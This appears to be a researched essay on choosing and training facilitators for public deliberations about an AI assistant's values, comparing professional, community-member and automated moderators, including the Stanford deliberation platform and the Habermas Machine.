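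Moderators of Deliberative Polls have less to learn because their job is narrower. Participants report their opinions in a survey, so the moderator doesn't need to steer the group towards agreement or write its conclusions. She mainly shares out speaking turns, keeps the discussion on the briefing materials and helps the group prepare questions for experts. Someone who does this well may still be unprepared to summarise a discussion.

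Facilitators who work on mini-publics insist that these are very different from ordinary workshops. One contributor to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *An honour, an adventure, and the most humbling experience* compares moving from ordinary workshops to a citizens' jury with moving from a drive to the shops to Formula One. People who sell a skill have a reason to call it difficult, but Carson also reports a case in Britain in which the participants themselves insisted on replacing their facilitator. She isn't sure whether people can learn these skills or simply have them, but she is optimistic. Her organisation was exploring apprenticeships, in which an extra facilitator joins a real event.

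### What changes with the method

In June 2019, researchers and the city administration of Magdeburg, Germany, asked 17 residents in three small groups to recommend ways to make the city centre better for pedestrians. Each group had three hours, the same briefing, a map and printed templates for its ideas.

The five people in the self-organised group had no facilitator. One man proposed a way of working, nobody objected aloud, and he ended up with 31% of the talking time, compared with an equal share of 20%. The others made a woman the scribe after he remarked that women mostly have better handwriting. She used the headings on the template to stop the group from moving on too soon. One person left after an hour and a half, and the rest finished fifteen minutes later, unsure whether they had to stay.

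The seven people in the multi-method group had a professional facilitator who kept changing the format. They worked alone, in pairs and as a group, telephoned acquaintances who might see things differently, and studied profiles of people who weren't there, such as a delivery driver. The last group, of five people, used dynamic facilitation. They sat in a row facing a professional facilitator and four flip charts, and spoke to her one at a time for as long as they liked. She wrote down their solutions, concerns, information and questions while the others listened, sometimes with their heads in their hands.

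Participants then filled in a survey, and these are some of the average scores. Higher numbers mean more of whatever the row describes.

| | Self-organised | Multi-method | Dynamic facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Found it easy to bring in ideas | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Learned new things | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Heard different perspectives | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
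| Would become active with others in the city | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

People were happier with the result when they had a facilitator, but found it slightly easier to contribute without one. The professional facilitators didn't equalise speaking time, which followed a similar pattern in all three groups. The two quietest people in each group were women.

These numbers come from very few people. In a group of five, one person who answers 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by 0.8, so one or two participants could account for most of the gaps in the table. The gap in perspectives is too big to explain that way. Letting people speak at length may have brought out differences that stayed hidden in the friendlier multi-method session, but the five people who spoke at length may have disagreed more anyway. With only one group per method, it is impossible to tell which.

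If the first explanation is right, dynamic facilitation would suit a company that wants to know the range of opinion on its assistant, and the multi-method approach one that wants participants to keep working together. But the Magdeburg participants were discussing pavements, and it is harder to sit silently through a ten-minute speech when the speaker thinks you did something terrible.

Larger experiments have also found effects of method. Setälä and colleagues (2010) compared facilitated groups that had to reach a common conclusion with facilitated groups that voted by secret ballot. The procedure made no systematic difference to people's opinions, but those who had to agree learned more. Strandberg and colleagues (2019) found that discussion polarised like-minded people less when a trained facilitator enforced rules than when they talked freely. The study did not test the rules and the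 facilitator's training separately, so the rules might have worked just as well with an untrained person enforcing them.

### What nobody has isolated

The Magdeburg experiment doesn't test training. Both facilitators were professionals, so any difference between their groups could come from their methods or from the two women themselves. Comparing either group with the self-organised one can't isolate the effect of training, because the facilitated groups also had a plan and someone in charge.

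The Finnish Deliberative Poll of November 2023, held with the country's parliament, comes closer to testing the effect of training because it used both professional and non-professional facilitators. Huttunen surveyed 20 of them about how they saw their tasks and the quality of the discussions, then compared their answers with participants' ratings and facilitators' field notes from the event. Her data can show whether professionals see the job differently and whether facilitators and participants agree about how a discussion went. They can't isolate the effect of training, because professionals also differ from the other facilitators in experience and in having chosen the work.

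The sample is also small. If ten of the twenty were professionals, and answers on a five-point scale typically varied by about a point, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 1.3 points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test could miss a smaller difference that mattered a great deal to participants.

The Australian Citizens' Parliament seated 150 people at 23 tables. *The Unsung Heroes of a Deliberative Process* (Hardy, Fisher and Hartz-Karp, 2013) describes its four layers of facilitation. Each table had its own facilitator. Two or three "floor walkers" each listened in on eight to eleven tables and reported by walkie-talkie to a coordinator, who passed problems on to the lead facilitators. The table facilitators met at the end of each day to discuss what had happened, and the organisers sometimes changed the design as a result. Experienced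 facilitators mentored inexperienced ones throughout.

Hardy and Fisher thought the system worked very well, but they were two of the people running it. Li, Ziwoya and colleagues (2013), in *Are They Doing What They Are Supposed to Do?*, studied how facilitators at the same event communicated, including whether they helped groups analyse the issue and kept the discussion equal and respectful. Analysing what facilitators say is a good way to find out whether they do what they were trained to do. But every table had a facilitator and every facilitator had the same support, so the Parliament had no untrained group for comparison.

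None of these studies isolates the effect of training. Selection also makes it hard to judge the training programmes by their graduates. The psychiatric wards picked respected colleagues, and Colorado State handpicked its students for years, so both might have had good facilitators without any course. Colorado State dropped its application process in spring 2026, which should make its students a fairer test of the teaching.

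To test the effect of training properly, researchers would recruit people who all want to facilitate, train a random half of them now and the rest later, and randomly assign both halves to tables with the same agenda. Observers who didn't know which facilitators had been trained could rate the discussions, and participants could check each summary against what they had said. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, a difference of half a standard deviation between tables, the researchers would need about 64 tables in each group. That is thirteen panels the size of the AI company's. No single company is likely to run that many on one question, but several organisations could pool their results.

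Until someone does this, the case for training rests on practitioners' judgment and common sense. Both are more convincing as evidence that training helps with specific skills, such as drawing out a silent participant or writing a summary that the dissenters accept, than as evidence that a trained person produces better conclusions.

### How much the facilitator has to know about AI

Carson prefers facilitators who know nothing about the topic, partly because they can learn alongside the participants. Colorado State, by contrast, briefs its students on the subject before each event. Its first attempt at the course failed because one semester was too short for students to understand a complex issue and then design and run a public meeting on it. A table facilitator doesn't have to design the meeting, so she can manage with much less preparation, though how much she needs depends on who else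 is in the room.

Without a fact-checker, she has to notice when the group is relying on something false. This panel's mistakes are fairly predictable. Someone may think a programmer typed in the assistant's answer about abortion, when companies mostly shape such answers through training and general instructions. Someone else may assume that the assistant gives every user the same answer, knows how old they are, or will change its answer for everybody after one user argues with it. Each of these mistakes affects the recommendation. If the panel wants different answers for children, for example, the assistant would have to know who is a child.

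A facilitator doesn't need to be able to explain the mathematics of machine learning, and if she knows more than the discussion requires, participants may defer to her on the moral question too. Knowing only a little can also cause trouble. If she has mainly read about the dangers of AI, she will correct the participant who exaggerates how reliable the assistant is but miss the one who exaggerates how manipulative it is, even if she is sincere.

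If the group's conclusion depends on a factual claim, the facilitator can ask a fact-checker in the room whether it is true, so she only has to notice the claim. This is easier for her, and also fairer if she does it for every such claim, not just those that sound wrong to her. She still has to recognise which questions aren't factual. "A machine can't have a view about abortion" sounds like a technical statement, but whether it is true depends on what having a view means, and the fact-checker has no special authority on that.

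One fact-checker won't be enough for ten tables unless the organisers prepare. If each table raises a factual question every twenty minutes and each question takes five minutes to answer, an hour's thirty questions would take 150 minutes, so the event would need three fact-checkers. If a printed sheet answers two-thirds of the questions, one person can just about keep up with the remaining ten. The organisers would have to revise the sheet before every event, because companies change their products often. Someone outside the company's marketing department should write it.

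A fact-checker doesn't help the facilitator summarize what participants say. Suppose a participant says that the company should put the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation, rather than train it into the model. A facilitator who doesn't understand this may write that he wanted "clearer instructions" and leave out his point that the company should be able to change the rule easily. She could ask him to explain it in plain words, which would also help the other five people at the table.

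Someone who can already facilitate could probably learn all this in half a day, and most of that time should go on practice. A trainer could read out claims that favour each side, some false, some true and some moral, and have trainees decide on the spot whether to let each claim pass, check it or ask the speaker what they mean.

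## Community members as facilitators

A facilitator who lives among the participants may already know about conflicts between them that no course could teach her, such as which two people stopped speaking after a funeral. She can learn in half a day of training which claims about AI to check. Participants may also trust her because they know her, and this kind of trust fails in different circumstances from trust based on a facilitator having no stake in the answer.

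### Trusting a stranger or a neighbour

Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, compared two kinds of mediator. People trust an outsider-neutral because she has no connection with either side, and an insider-partial because he comes from within the conflict and they know him personally. Wehr and Lederach describe the insider's relationship with the parties as *confianza*, Spanish for trust. The relationship exists before the mediation and continues afterwards, so an insider who cheats one side has to go on living near them.

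Their main example is the conflict in 1980s Nicaragua between the Sandinista government and Indigenous leaders from the Atlantic coast. The government and YATAMA, an Indigenous organisation, together asked the Moravian Church and CEPAD, an association of Protestant churches, to conciliate between them, according to INCORE's *Agreement on the Functions of the Conciliation Commission*. Many of the coast's Indigenous people were Moravians, so the church was connected to the dispute. Its pastors had also built good relationships with the Sandinistas in the early 1980s, and the magazine For A Change reports that this made them acceptable to the government.

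The word "partial" is therefore a little misleading. Adamson (2022), in *Insider Understandings of Reconciliation*, defines insider-partials as people who have the trust of several parties to a conflict and still live where it is happening. Someone whom only one side trusts is closer to that side's representative. The church volunteer who applied to run table four has *confianza* with the believers there but with no one else. The Nicaraguan parties also chose their mediators, whereas panel members seldom choose their facilitators.

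The Nicaraguan case shows that insiders can mediate a bitter conflict, but one case can't show how often they succeed. Lederach also helped run the process he was writing about. He was finishing a doctoral thesis in Costa Rica when the team asked him to join as a technical assistant, and he spent two years on the negotiations. So the team included an outsider too, and Wehr and Lederach credit the combination of insiders and outsiders.

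Participants won't trust an outside facilitator if they doubt that she is independent, for instance because the AI company is paying her, or if they think she can't understand them. A community member can't rely on her existing relationships for trust if some participants don't share them, or if participants who seem to trust her are only obeying her.

An insider can apply the same rules to everyone, but participants have more reason to doubt that he will. The OSCE, a security organisation whose members include most European states, warns that insiders may have a stake in the conflict and often favour a particular outcome.

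### What an insider knows

Suppose the AI company also asks a parish in a small town to discuss what its assistant should say about abortion, and the woman who runs the parish food bank facilitates. She speaks the way the participants do. If their usual word for abortion is also an accusation, she will notice that using it makes a question leading, which a visitor who knows only the word's dictionary meaning might miss.

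The food bank organiser may also know why someone is silent. A young man who says nothing for an hour could be shy, or he could be reluctant to speak in front of his mother-in-law. A stranger might embarrass him by inviting him to speak, whereas the organiser could move him to another table before the discussion starts.

Insiders also know simpler things about their group. During the Women's Institute session, Davies gave each table printed pictures of AI and asked the women to choose one that matched how they felt. He hadn't thought about how the activity would work for the several women who were visually impaired, a problem someone from the branch could have warned him about.

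Insiders also get people to come. *The Inside Story* (2017), a study by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates armed conflicts, reports that communities in conflict often prefer insiders who know the situation and stay committed. People who think AI companies consult the public for show might ignore a stranger sent by the company but come if the food bank organiser asks them. The company then benefits from her reputation, and if it ignores what the parish recommends, her neighbours will blame her, whereas a visiting facilitator would already have left.

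People may also feel more strongly that a conclusion is their own, and be more willing to act on it, if they reached it without an outsider in charge. The People's Consultation on AI in Canada, which closed in March 2026, relied on groups organising themselves. According to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, it accepted the results of neighbourhood discussions and provided facilitation tools to help people write submissions together.

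Community members also cost less than professionals, which matters a great deal for large projects. Three hundred assemblies of 30 people, seated at tables of six, need 1,500 table facilitators. If professionals charged $500 a day, their fees for a two-day event in every location would total $1.5 million, before travel. Few organisations that want to consult the public about AI have that much to spend, so without local volunteers they would often have no facilitators.

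### Speaking in front of the neighbours

The continuing relationship that makes people trust an insider can also stop them from speaking. A woman who had an abortion at nineteen might mention it to a visiting facilitator but not to the food bank organiser she'll see again on Tuesday. An outside facilitator would solve only part of this problem, because the five neighbours at her table would still hear the story. She could write it down anonymously, but in a small parish people may recognise her from the details.

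Local status is another difficulty. One man dominated Magdeburg's self-organised group although nobody had put him in charge. In the parish, people have known for years whose opinion counts. If the priest facilitates, few participants will want to tell him that an AI assistant should help a girl find a clinic. If he only participates and the food bank organiser facilitates, she has to decide whether to interrupt him, knowing she may need his permission to use the hall next week.

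She may also have a personal stake. Perhaps her daughter had an abortion, or the food bank depends on a donor who campaigns against abortion. Insiders often have stakes like these, and the people who know about them may be too polite to mention them.

Neighbours have a reason to agree in public, because they have to get along afterwards. Unanimity in a parish may therefore be less informative than unanimity on a panel of strangers. A secret ballot is an easy way to check whether people really agree. If nobody objects aloud but 12 of 30 people vote against the recommendation, the company learns both that the parish is divided and that its members don't feel free to say so.

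### Union leaders in Myanmar

The best experimental evidence on insiders comes from garment workers discussing their pay. *Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment conducted with the Confederation of Trade Unions in Myanmar as it prepared for negotiations over the national minimum wage. Between December 2019 and March 2020, workers from 17 factories met on Sundays in 202 groups of five or six. Each group had 30 minutes to discuss what the minimum wage should be and what they expected it to be, then five minutes to write a summary for the confederation.

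The researchers randomly assigned some groups a union leader from the workers' own factory, others a leader from a different factory, and the rest no leader. These were line leaders, unpaid volunteers who pass information between workers and the elected union officials. Nobody announced them or told them what to do. In surveys before and after the discussion, 914 workers reported the daily wage they wanted and the one they expected. The researchers measured how far each worker's answer was from the median answer of the union leaders in the worker's own factory. For groups with a leader from another factory, the researchers used the median answer of that factory's leaders instead.

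| Outcome | Groups with no leader | Change with a leader from the same factory | Change with a leader from another factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the wage the union leaders wanted | 1,194 kyat | −302 kyat | −211 kyat |
| Distance from the wage the group's median worker had wanted | 992 kyat | −140 kyat | +3 kyat |
| Distance from the wage the union leaders expected | 654 kyat | −51 kyat | +50 kyat |
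| Words spoken by probable workers | 873 | about −41% | about −16% |

Across both kinds of leader, groups' distance from the union's preferred wage fell by 266 kyat, or 22%. For comparison, the minimum wage was 4,800 kyat a day. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 39%, so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size. Groups didn't move detectably towards the wage their own median worker had wanted, which they should have done if the leaders had mainly been helping workers find their common view.

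The leaders changed what workers wanted but not what they predicted. Boudreau and colleagues point out that the predictions were closer together to begin with, and that line leaders had little inside information about the negotiations. Still, deliberations about AI values are mainly about what people want, which these insiders did influence.

Workers enjoyed the groups with union leaders more, so a commissioner who judged the facilitation by a satisfaction survey would have wanted more union leaders. Workers in these groups also felt much more strongly that they had reached a consensus. They were partly right, since the spread of preferred wages within groups fell by 29%. Observers rated these discussions as more active, with fewer people distracted.

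Counting who speaks wouldn't reliably reveal the influence either. Some line leaders closely resembled elected union presidents in personality, ability and experience. In an exploratory analysis, these leaders moved workers towards the union's position at least as much as other line leaders did, but reduced workers' speech far less. A persuasive insider may therefore be able to steer a group while letting everyone talk. The speech figures may be inaccurate, because the recordings didn't identify the speakers and transcribers had to guess who the leader was from how people talked. If they picked a talkative worker by mistake, the remaining workers would seem quieter than they were.

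The effect of the leaders' ties to the workers is less clear. Leaders from the workers' own factory seemed to have a somewhat larger effect, but the difference could easily be chance, and the effect of leaders from other factories wasn't statistically significant on its own. Boudreau and colleagues think the leaders' personal qualities and the information they brought mattered more than their social ties or official role. In groups with an identifiable leader, leaders made up 19% of the members, but 39% of the time they were the first to mention the preferred wage that the group wrote down.

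Some of this influence may have been reasonable, since union leaders may know more than most workers about living costs or negotiating tactics. But the confederation wanted the discussions partly to learn what workers thought, and the groups with leaders partly repeated its own position back to it.

The experiment leaves open whether community members can facilitate impartially, because nobody asked these leaders to. They belonged to the organisation that would use the results, and they supported its campaign. Observers found that groups with a leader were no more likely than groups without one to have someone actively facilitating or asking for workers' opinions. The leaders in São Tomé did run their meetings, but they too had their own positions and no script to keep them neutral. A better test would add groups in which the union leader had learned to facilitate, had promised to keep the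 union's figure out of the discussion, and knew someone would check.

The experiment gives organisers a reason to be careful about who volunteers. The leaders were more outgoing, conscientious and altruistic than other workers, and 40% of the line leaders said their union work had put them at a disadvantage in the factory. Organisers would hope to recruit people like this. But someone who gives up two Saturdays to run a discussion about AI and abortion probably cares about one of those subjects, and may be good at persuading people.

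### A toolkit for anyone who wants to hold an assembly

The Citizens' Track on AI is the largest current plan for community members to facilitate discussions of AI. It is a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, and the Women's Institute session was a trial for it. Davies describes three formats.

| Format | Length | Who takes part | What guides the discussion | Result |
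|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | Whoever accepts an open invitation | Simple materials and a menu of questions | Questions or views, collected informally |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours over 1 or 2 days | 15 to 50 people, whom organisers invite with diversity in mind | A structured agenda and discussion modules with common questions | Individual and shared views, and proposed actions |
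| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours over 4 to 6 days | 30 to 100 people chosen by lot | Expert speakers and expert facilitation | A report with recommendations |

Davies lists expert facilitation only for the citizens' assembly. The community assembly depends on insiders more than the other formats do, because it can last two days and has to produce shared views, usually without a professional facilitator. Citizens' Track on AI's *Community Assembly Toolkit Co-design* (2026) calls these assemblies "independently organised gatherings" and announces a plan to write a toolkit for them with practitioners during October 2026.

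The campaign's plans far exceed its resources. In July 2026, its interim secretariat, the British organisation Connected by Data (2026), wanted hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but had no dedicated budget for the next steps. A month later, Macaulay (2026) wrote in *Weeknotes* that the organisation was approaching the final six months of its planned five-year life and discussing what might come next.

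So far, the campaign has produced a white paper, a collection of more than 80 case studies and the village hall trial. It scheduled workshops on the toolkit for mid-September, one online and others in San Francisco and Washington, according to the Citizens' Track on AI. The CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the notice for the Washington workshop, still described the toolkit as something to create in October, so there are no results yet from assemblies using it.

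With a toolkit, experienced outsiders could design the process once and insiders could then run the discussions. This is a sensible division of the work, since professional facilitators say that designing the process is most of the job. But designers need to write down a lot that they normally keep in their heads. Davies knew which issues each of his pictures could raise and realised that other facilitators would need notes. He also tried to write reusable guides to his activities on the morning of the session but ran out of time. Any slant in a shared toolkit would also affect every assembly that used it. If Davies's session were the template, for example, every assembly would put hope after fear, as he did.

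Local volunteers will bring their own biases, which cancel out only if they point in different directions. Suppose 210 of 300 hosts like AI and 90 don't, and each host moves support for AI in their assembly ten points towards their own view. The average result will be four points too favourable, and holding another 300 assemblies with the same mix of hosts won't change that. People who like AI may be more likely to organise a discussion of it, although people who are angry about a local data centre may be just as keen.

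Whoever combines the results also needs to know that the assemblies took place. Davies considered using a photograph of each session as proof, but concluded that consent is often hard to get and a photograph doesn't prove much.

### Which community

An assistant with users in a hundred countries has no obvious community, and the choice of community determines who counts as an insider.

Residents are a good choice when the decision belongs to their own government. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, chosen by lot, spent three weekends discussing how the county should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. According to Cascade Business News' *Central Oregon Civic Action Project Accepting Applications for AI-Focused Civic Assembly*, a 30-person assembly planned for December 2026 in Central Oregon will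 consider how the public should take part in local and state decisions about AI. These residents have a claim to take part because they will live with what their governments decide, but they have no similar claim to decide what an AI assistant tells a girl in Lagos.

Users are the people the assistant talks to, but most have only the product in common. An "insider" among them would probably be an enthusiast. Choosing users as the community also leaves out people who refuse to use AI and people users ask about, such as a woman whose boyfriend wants the assistant's help in talking her out of an abortion.

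Workers may know more about the consequences. A nurse at a pregnancy clinic meets patients who have already asked a chatbot, and could tell the company which answers frightened them. She might also worry that the assistant will replace part of her job. If her union supplies the facilitators, it may have a position on that, and the Myanmar experiment suggests that the position will enter the discussion.

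A faith group is more of a community than any of these, since its members share texts, leaders and a way of arguing about right and wrong. A facilitator from the group could let people cite scripture as a reason without asking them to explain it in secular terms. But the group isn't a single community to all its members. A priest is an insider to the parish council but an authority figure to a seventeen-year-old parishioner, who may feel closer to a stranger her own age.

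No single answer will suit an AI assistant used worldwide. The company should hold discussions in several communities, chosen by who will bear the consequences, and shouldn't let one community speak for the rest. It should also check whether each participant sees the facilitator as an insider. Before the event, organisers could ask participants privately whether they could speak freely in front of the proposed facilitator. If two of the six people at a table say no, she isn't an insider to them, even if she has lived in the town for years.

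### Pairing an insider with an outsider

Wehr and Lederach recommend mediation teams that include both insiders and outsiders, because the insiders' knowledge and continuing presence complement the outsiders' distance from the parties. In the parish, the food bank organiser could run the discussion while a visitor keeps track of who has spoken and writes a separate summary.

A visiting facilitator and a local organiser can each notice things the other would miss. The visitor may report that the parish listened to the priest with great respect, and the organiser can explain that half of them were furious. She can also warn him that a question was insulting before he repeats it at the next table. He can ask her why she never called on the woman by the door, or why her summary omits the only person who disagreed with the priest. A participant who can't say something in front of her neighbours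 could give him a written note, since he will leave after the deliberation.

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis divided the work in a similar way. A hundred people, chosen by lot from around the world, met by video, and trained facilitators ran their small groups. Local organisations known as community hosts recruited participants in their own areas, helped them get online and often interpreted for them. This let people who didn't speak English or own a computer take part. It also gave the hosts a good deal of influence, because a host who interprets for someone controls what the rest of the group hears from them.

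Translation can defeat the purpose of pairing. If the visitor doesn't speak the parish's language and relies on the organiser to translate, he can check only what she chooses to tell him. He needs to speak the language or have someone else translate a recording afterwards.

The outsider and the local organiser also need roughly equal power. The outsider usually brings the money and has direct contact with the commissioner. In *Partnering for Peace*, a dissertation on partnerships between local and foreign peacebuilders, Cohen (2013) argues that these partnerships need extra sensitivity when the outsiders come from richer countries. If the outsider can overrule the organiser whenever they disagree, the organiser is only there to make the outsider welcome. It would be better to let either of them pause the discussion, and to send the company a summary from each if they can't agree on one.

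Clingendael (2023), a Dutch institute for international relations, quotes the UN Development Programme's view that outside support can help insiders where trusted intermediaries or safe places to talk are missing, but that many insiders do well without it. An outside partner also won't correct a bias that both facilitators share, such as enthusiasm for AI. A second insider with the opposite view might be a better check than any outsider, although participants may then be distracted by looking for signs of conflict between the two.

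Pairing every local facilitator with an outsider would remove most of the savings from using volunteers. Organisers of 300 assemblies could instead send outsiders to 30 of them, chosen at random, and compare the results with those from the other 270. If support for a proposal had a standard deviation of 20 points across assemblies, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference. It could miss smaller effects, but it would probably show whether people reach very different conclusions when an outsider is present.

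## Automated moderators and mediators

Software can run a discussion for much less than a professional charges, so an organiser running 300 assemblies on a small budget may prefer it to volunteers or visiting outsiders. A rule-based moderator queues speakers, limits their time and prompts people who have gone quiet. A language-model mediator is a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes statements a group is likely to accept. Because these jobs are so different, evidence about a speaking queue is almost no help in judging whether a machine-written statement is fair.

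### An hour with a rule-based moderator

Stanford University's online deliberation platform has hosted more than 30,000 people since 2018. Its builders, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, explain how it works in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) and list its larger events, including forums for Meta on generative AI and AI agents.

Suppose the AI company moves its panel onto this platform. The software suits video rooms of 8 to 15 people, so the sixty members would meet in six rooms of ten. Organisers first load an agenda with arguments for and against each proposal. When members arrive, the software assigns them to rooms at random, plays instructions and prompts them to introduce themselves.

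Everyone's microphone starts muted. A participant who wants to speak clicks a button and gets 45 seconds, or joins a queue that everyone can see. Anyone who wants longer has to rejoin at the back of the queue. Participants can also interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. In an hour-long session, instructions take about five minutes and the closing stage takes fifteen, so a group of ten has time for roughly 53 full turns, or about five each.

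If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole room. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, such as "you haven't spoken for a while. We would like to hear what you think." Some prompts include the listed argument that the room has discussed least, based on a live transcript. A private prompt can encourage one person without the others noticing, which is hard for a facilitator to do at a physical table, but the software doesn't detect why that person is silent.

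Any participant can call a private poll on whether to move to the next item. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes. If only three people in a group of ten respond, two of them can end the discussion. The software prompts the group to move on at 90% and again at 100% of an item's allotted time, and normally forces the move at 120%.

In the closing stage, each participant can submit a question for a panel of experts. The group ranks the questions, suggests improvements and votes for two to send. A Deliberative Poll then ends with a survey, so the software never has to summarise participants' views.

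People still supervise the automated moderation. A word filter and an automatic toxicity score flag possible abuse, and participants can report one another. The software then polls the people in the room who weren't involved and sends the result to a human supervisor, who can watch unseen, send a message, or mute or remove someone. Gelauff and colleagues require a person in the loop for "most" AI interventions in live discussions. The automatic prompts seem to be the main exception, though people approve the arguments in them beforehand.

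### A round with a language-model mediator

The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of communication and consensus. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, published their experiments with it in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a round that takes about 15 minutes.

Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote. Finally, participants choose between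 the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election contributed most to the system's success, according to tests in which the researchers removed parts of it. It also makes one moral choice unusually visible. Suppose the system has two drafts for table four, where four people want the assistant to set out both sides of the abortion debate and keep any view to itself. The plain draft says just that. The candid draft adds that declining to take a side is itself a choice, which the assistant should admit. The two dissenters care about this because they think an assistant that won't take a side is dodging. These are the predicted scores out of seven:

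| | Each of the four | Each of the two dissenters | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 7 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| Candid draft | 5 | 5 | 30 | 5 |

The plain draft wins a vote by four to two and also has the higher total score. The candid draft wins if the rule is to please the least satisfied person as much as possible. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could use either score-based rule. The 2024 version used rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate how strongly they feel. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. A human facilitator also chooses a rule when she writes her summary, but probably without noticing, and the company can't look up which one she used.

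But the simulated election can only choose among drafts that the first model has written. If none of the 32 drafts mentions dodging, the dissenters have to raise it in their criticisms. A draft can also win by being vague. Everyone at table four might accept "the assistant should treat abortion with care and respect", but the company would learn almost nothing from it.

The Habermas Machine is designed to find agreement, as a mediator does, but finding agreement isn't the panel's task. It also doesn't manage conversation. Participants in the study typed their opinions and criticisms instead of talking to one another, so they mostly encountered other people's reasons through the group statement. This is a limited form of deliberation, although some people would find it easier to type an opinion about abortion than to say it aloud.

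### How the machines compare with people

Stanford's researchers first claimed that their automated moderator was on par with human moderators after an online deliberation in Japan. Participants were about as satisfied as those at an earlier in-person event on a very similar topic. This was encouraging but weak evidence, because the two events involved different people at different times. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, also reports ratings at least as high as in projects with human moderators. Their study had nearly 1,000 people in 104 automated groups, but the control group of almost 700 only answered surveys. The study can therefore show how the whole process affected people's opinions, but not whether a human moderator would have done better.

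A Finnish experiment, part of the 2023 Deliberative Poll whose facilitators Huttunen surveyed, made the comparison using random assignment. Researchers from Åbo Akademi University and elsewhere assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in one of three ways. According to Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, 237 used the Stanford platform, while 234 met by video and 200 in a Helsinki hotel, both with human moderators. The same moderators worked online and in the hotel, after four training sessions.

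Opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised under all three arrangements, and participants learned about the issues in each. Herne and Grönlund conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that overall the arrangement didn't affect the outcome, though how far opinions moved differed slightly. Herne adds in Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* that the automated version was considerably cheaper. Gelauff and colleagues report mostly the same results from a later randomised trial in Nepal with an audio-only version of the platform.

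The Finnish result is the best evidence for automated moderation, but it is easy to overinterpret. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, had predicted that opinion changes wouldn't differ between the arrangements, and an experiment that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. Average support for a trial of supervised drug consumption rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, comparing the automated groups with the human-moderated video groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 points, which is nearly as big as the whole average shift. The test would be even weaker if it allowed for groupmates influencing one another. Two of the researchers, James Fishkin and Alice Siu, also came from Stanford, where the platform was built.

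The human moderators also had a very limited job. They were to step in only if the discussion dried up, someone dominated or said nothing, or people were disrespectful. Grönlund and colleagues say that the software worked in the same way. So the experiment compared software with people instructed to behave much like it, in a format where nobody had to write a summary. It supports automating that job, but it didn't test whether software could replace a facilitator who helps two dissenters explain what they have in common.

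The Habermas Machine did better than its human competitors, but they weren't professional mediators. The 2024 researchers put people in groups of six and chose one member of each group at random to write its statements. The other five preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine produced a statement in seconds, while the human writers needed several minutes. This shows that the system can beat an ordinary participant at a writing task by a modest margin, but a professional with years of experience drafting joint statements might have beaten it.

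Groups in the study were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. On a panel about abortion, some people would welcome that as protection for the minority and others would call it a distortion. The company would need to know about it either way, because giving two dissenters the space of three makes their view look more common than it is.

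Participants' approval also can't show whether a statement is accurate, because the Habermas Machine selects statements by predicted approval. Garment workers in Myanmar enjoyed the discussions in which union leaders influenced them. People may similarly prefer a well-written statement that has moved them slightly away from what they think. A better check would be to ask each participant a week later, without showing them the statement, what the group had agreed on and what they still disputed.

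### Knowing when to intervene

A rule-based moderator intervenes when a timer runs out. To work more like a human facilitator, a language model would have to judge when a discussion needs help, and there is some evidence that models are bad at this.

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, gave ten people and six language models the same 721 excerpts, each six comments long, from online forums, debates and other discussions. They asked whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or do nothing. The people mostly preferred to do nothing, while the models chose to intervene much more often. In 36 excerpts, none of the people agreed with the choice most of the models made. The researchers examined the five most extreme cases closely and found commenters telling stories or comparing experiences, which the models may have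 treated as an occasion for praise.

If a woman in a discussion about abortion is describing what happened to her at nineteen, an automated moderator that says "thank you for sharing that valuable perspective" is interrupting her. A man who gets no such thanks for his opinion may conclude that the moderator is on her side. Such moments will be common in these discussions.

Too much moderation can also reduce trust in the organisers. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) studied 510 people in Singapore who discussed population policy online. Those who experienced more moderation considered the procedure less fair and the resulting policy less legitimate.

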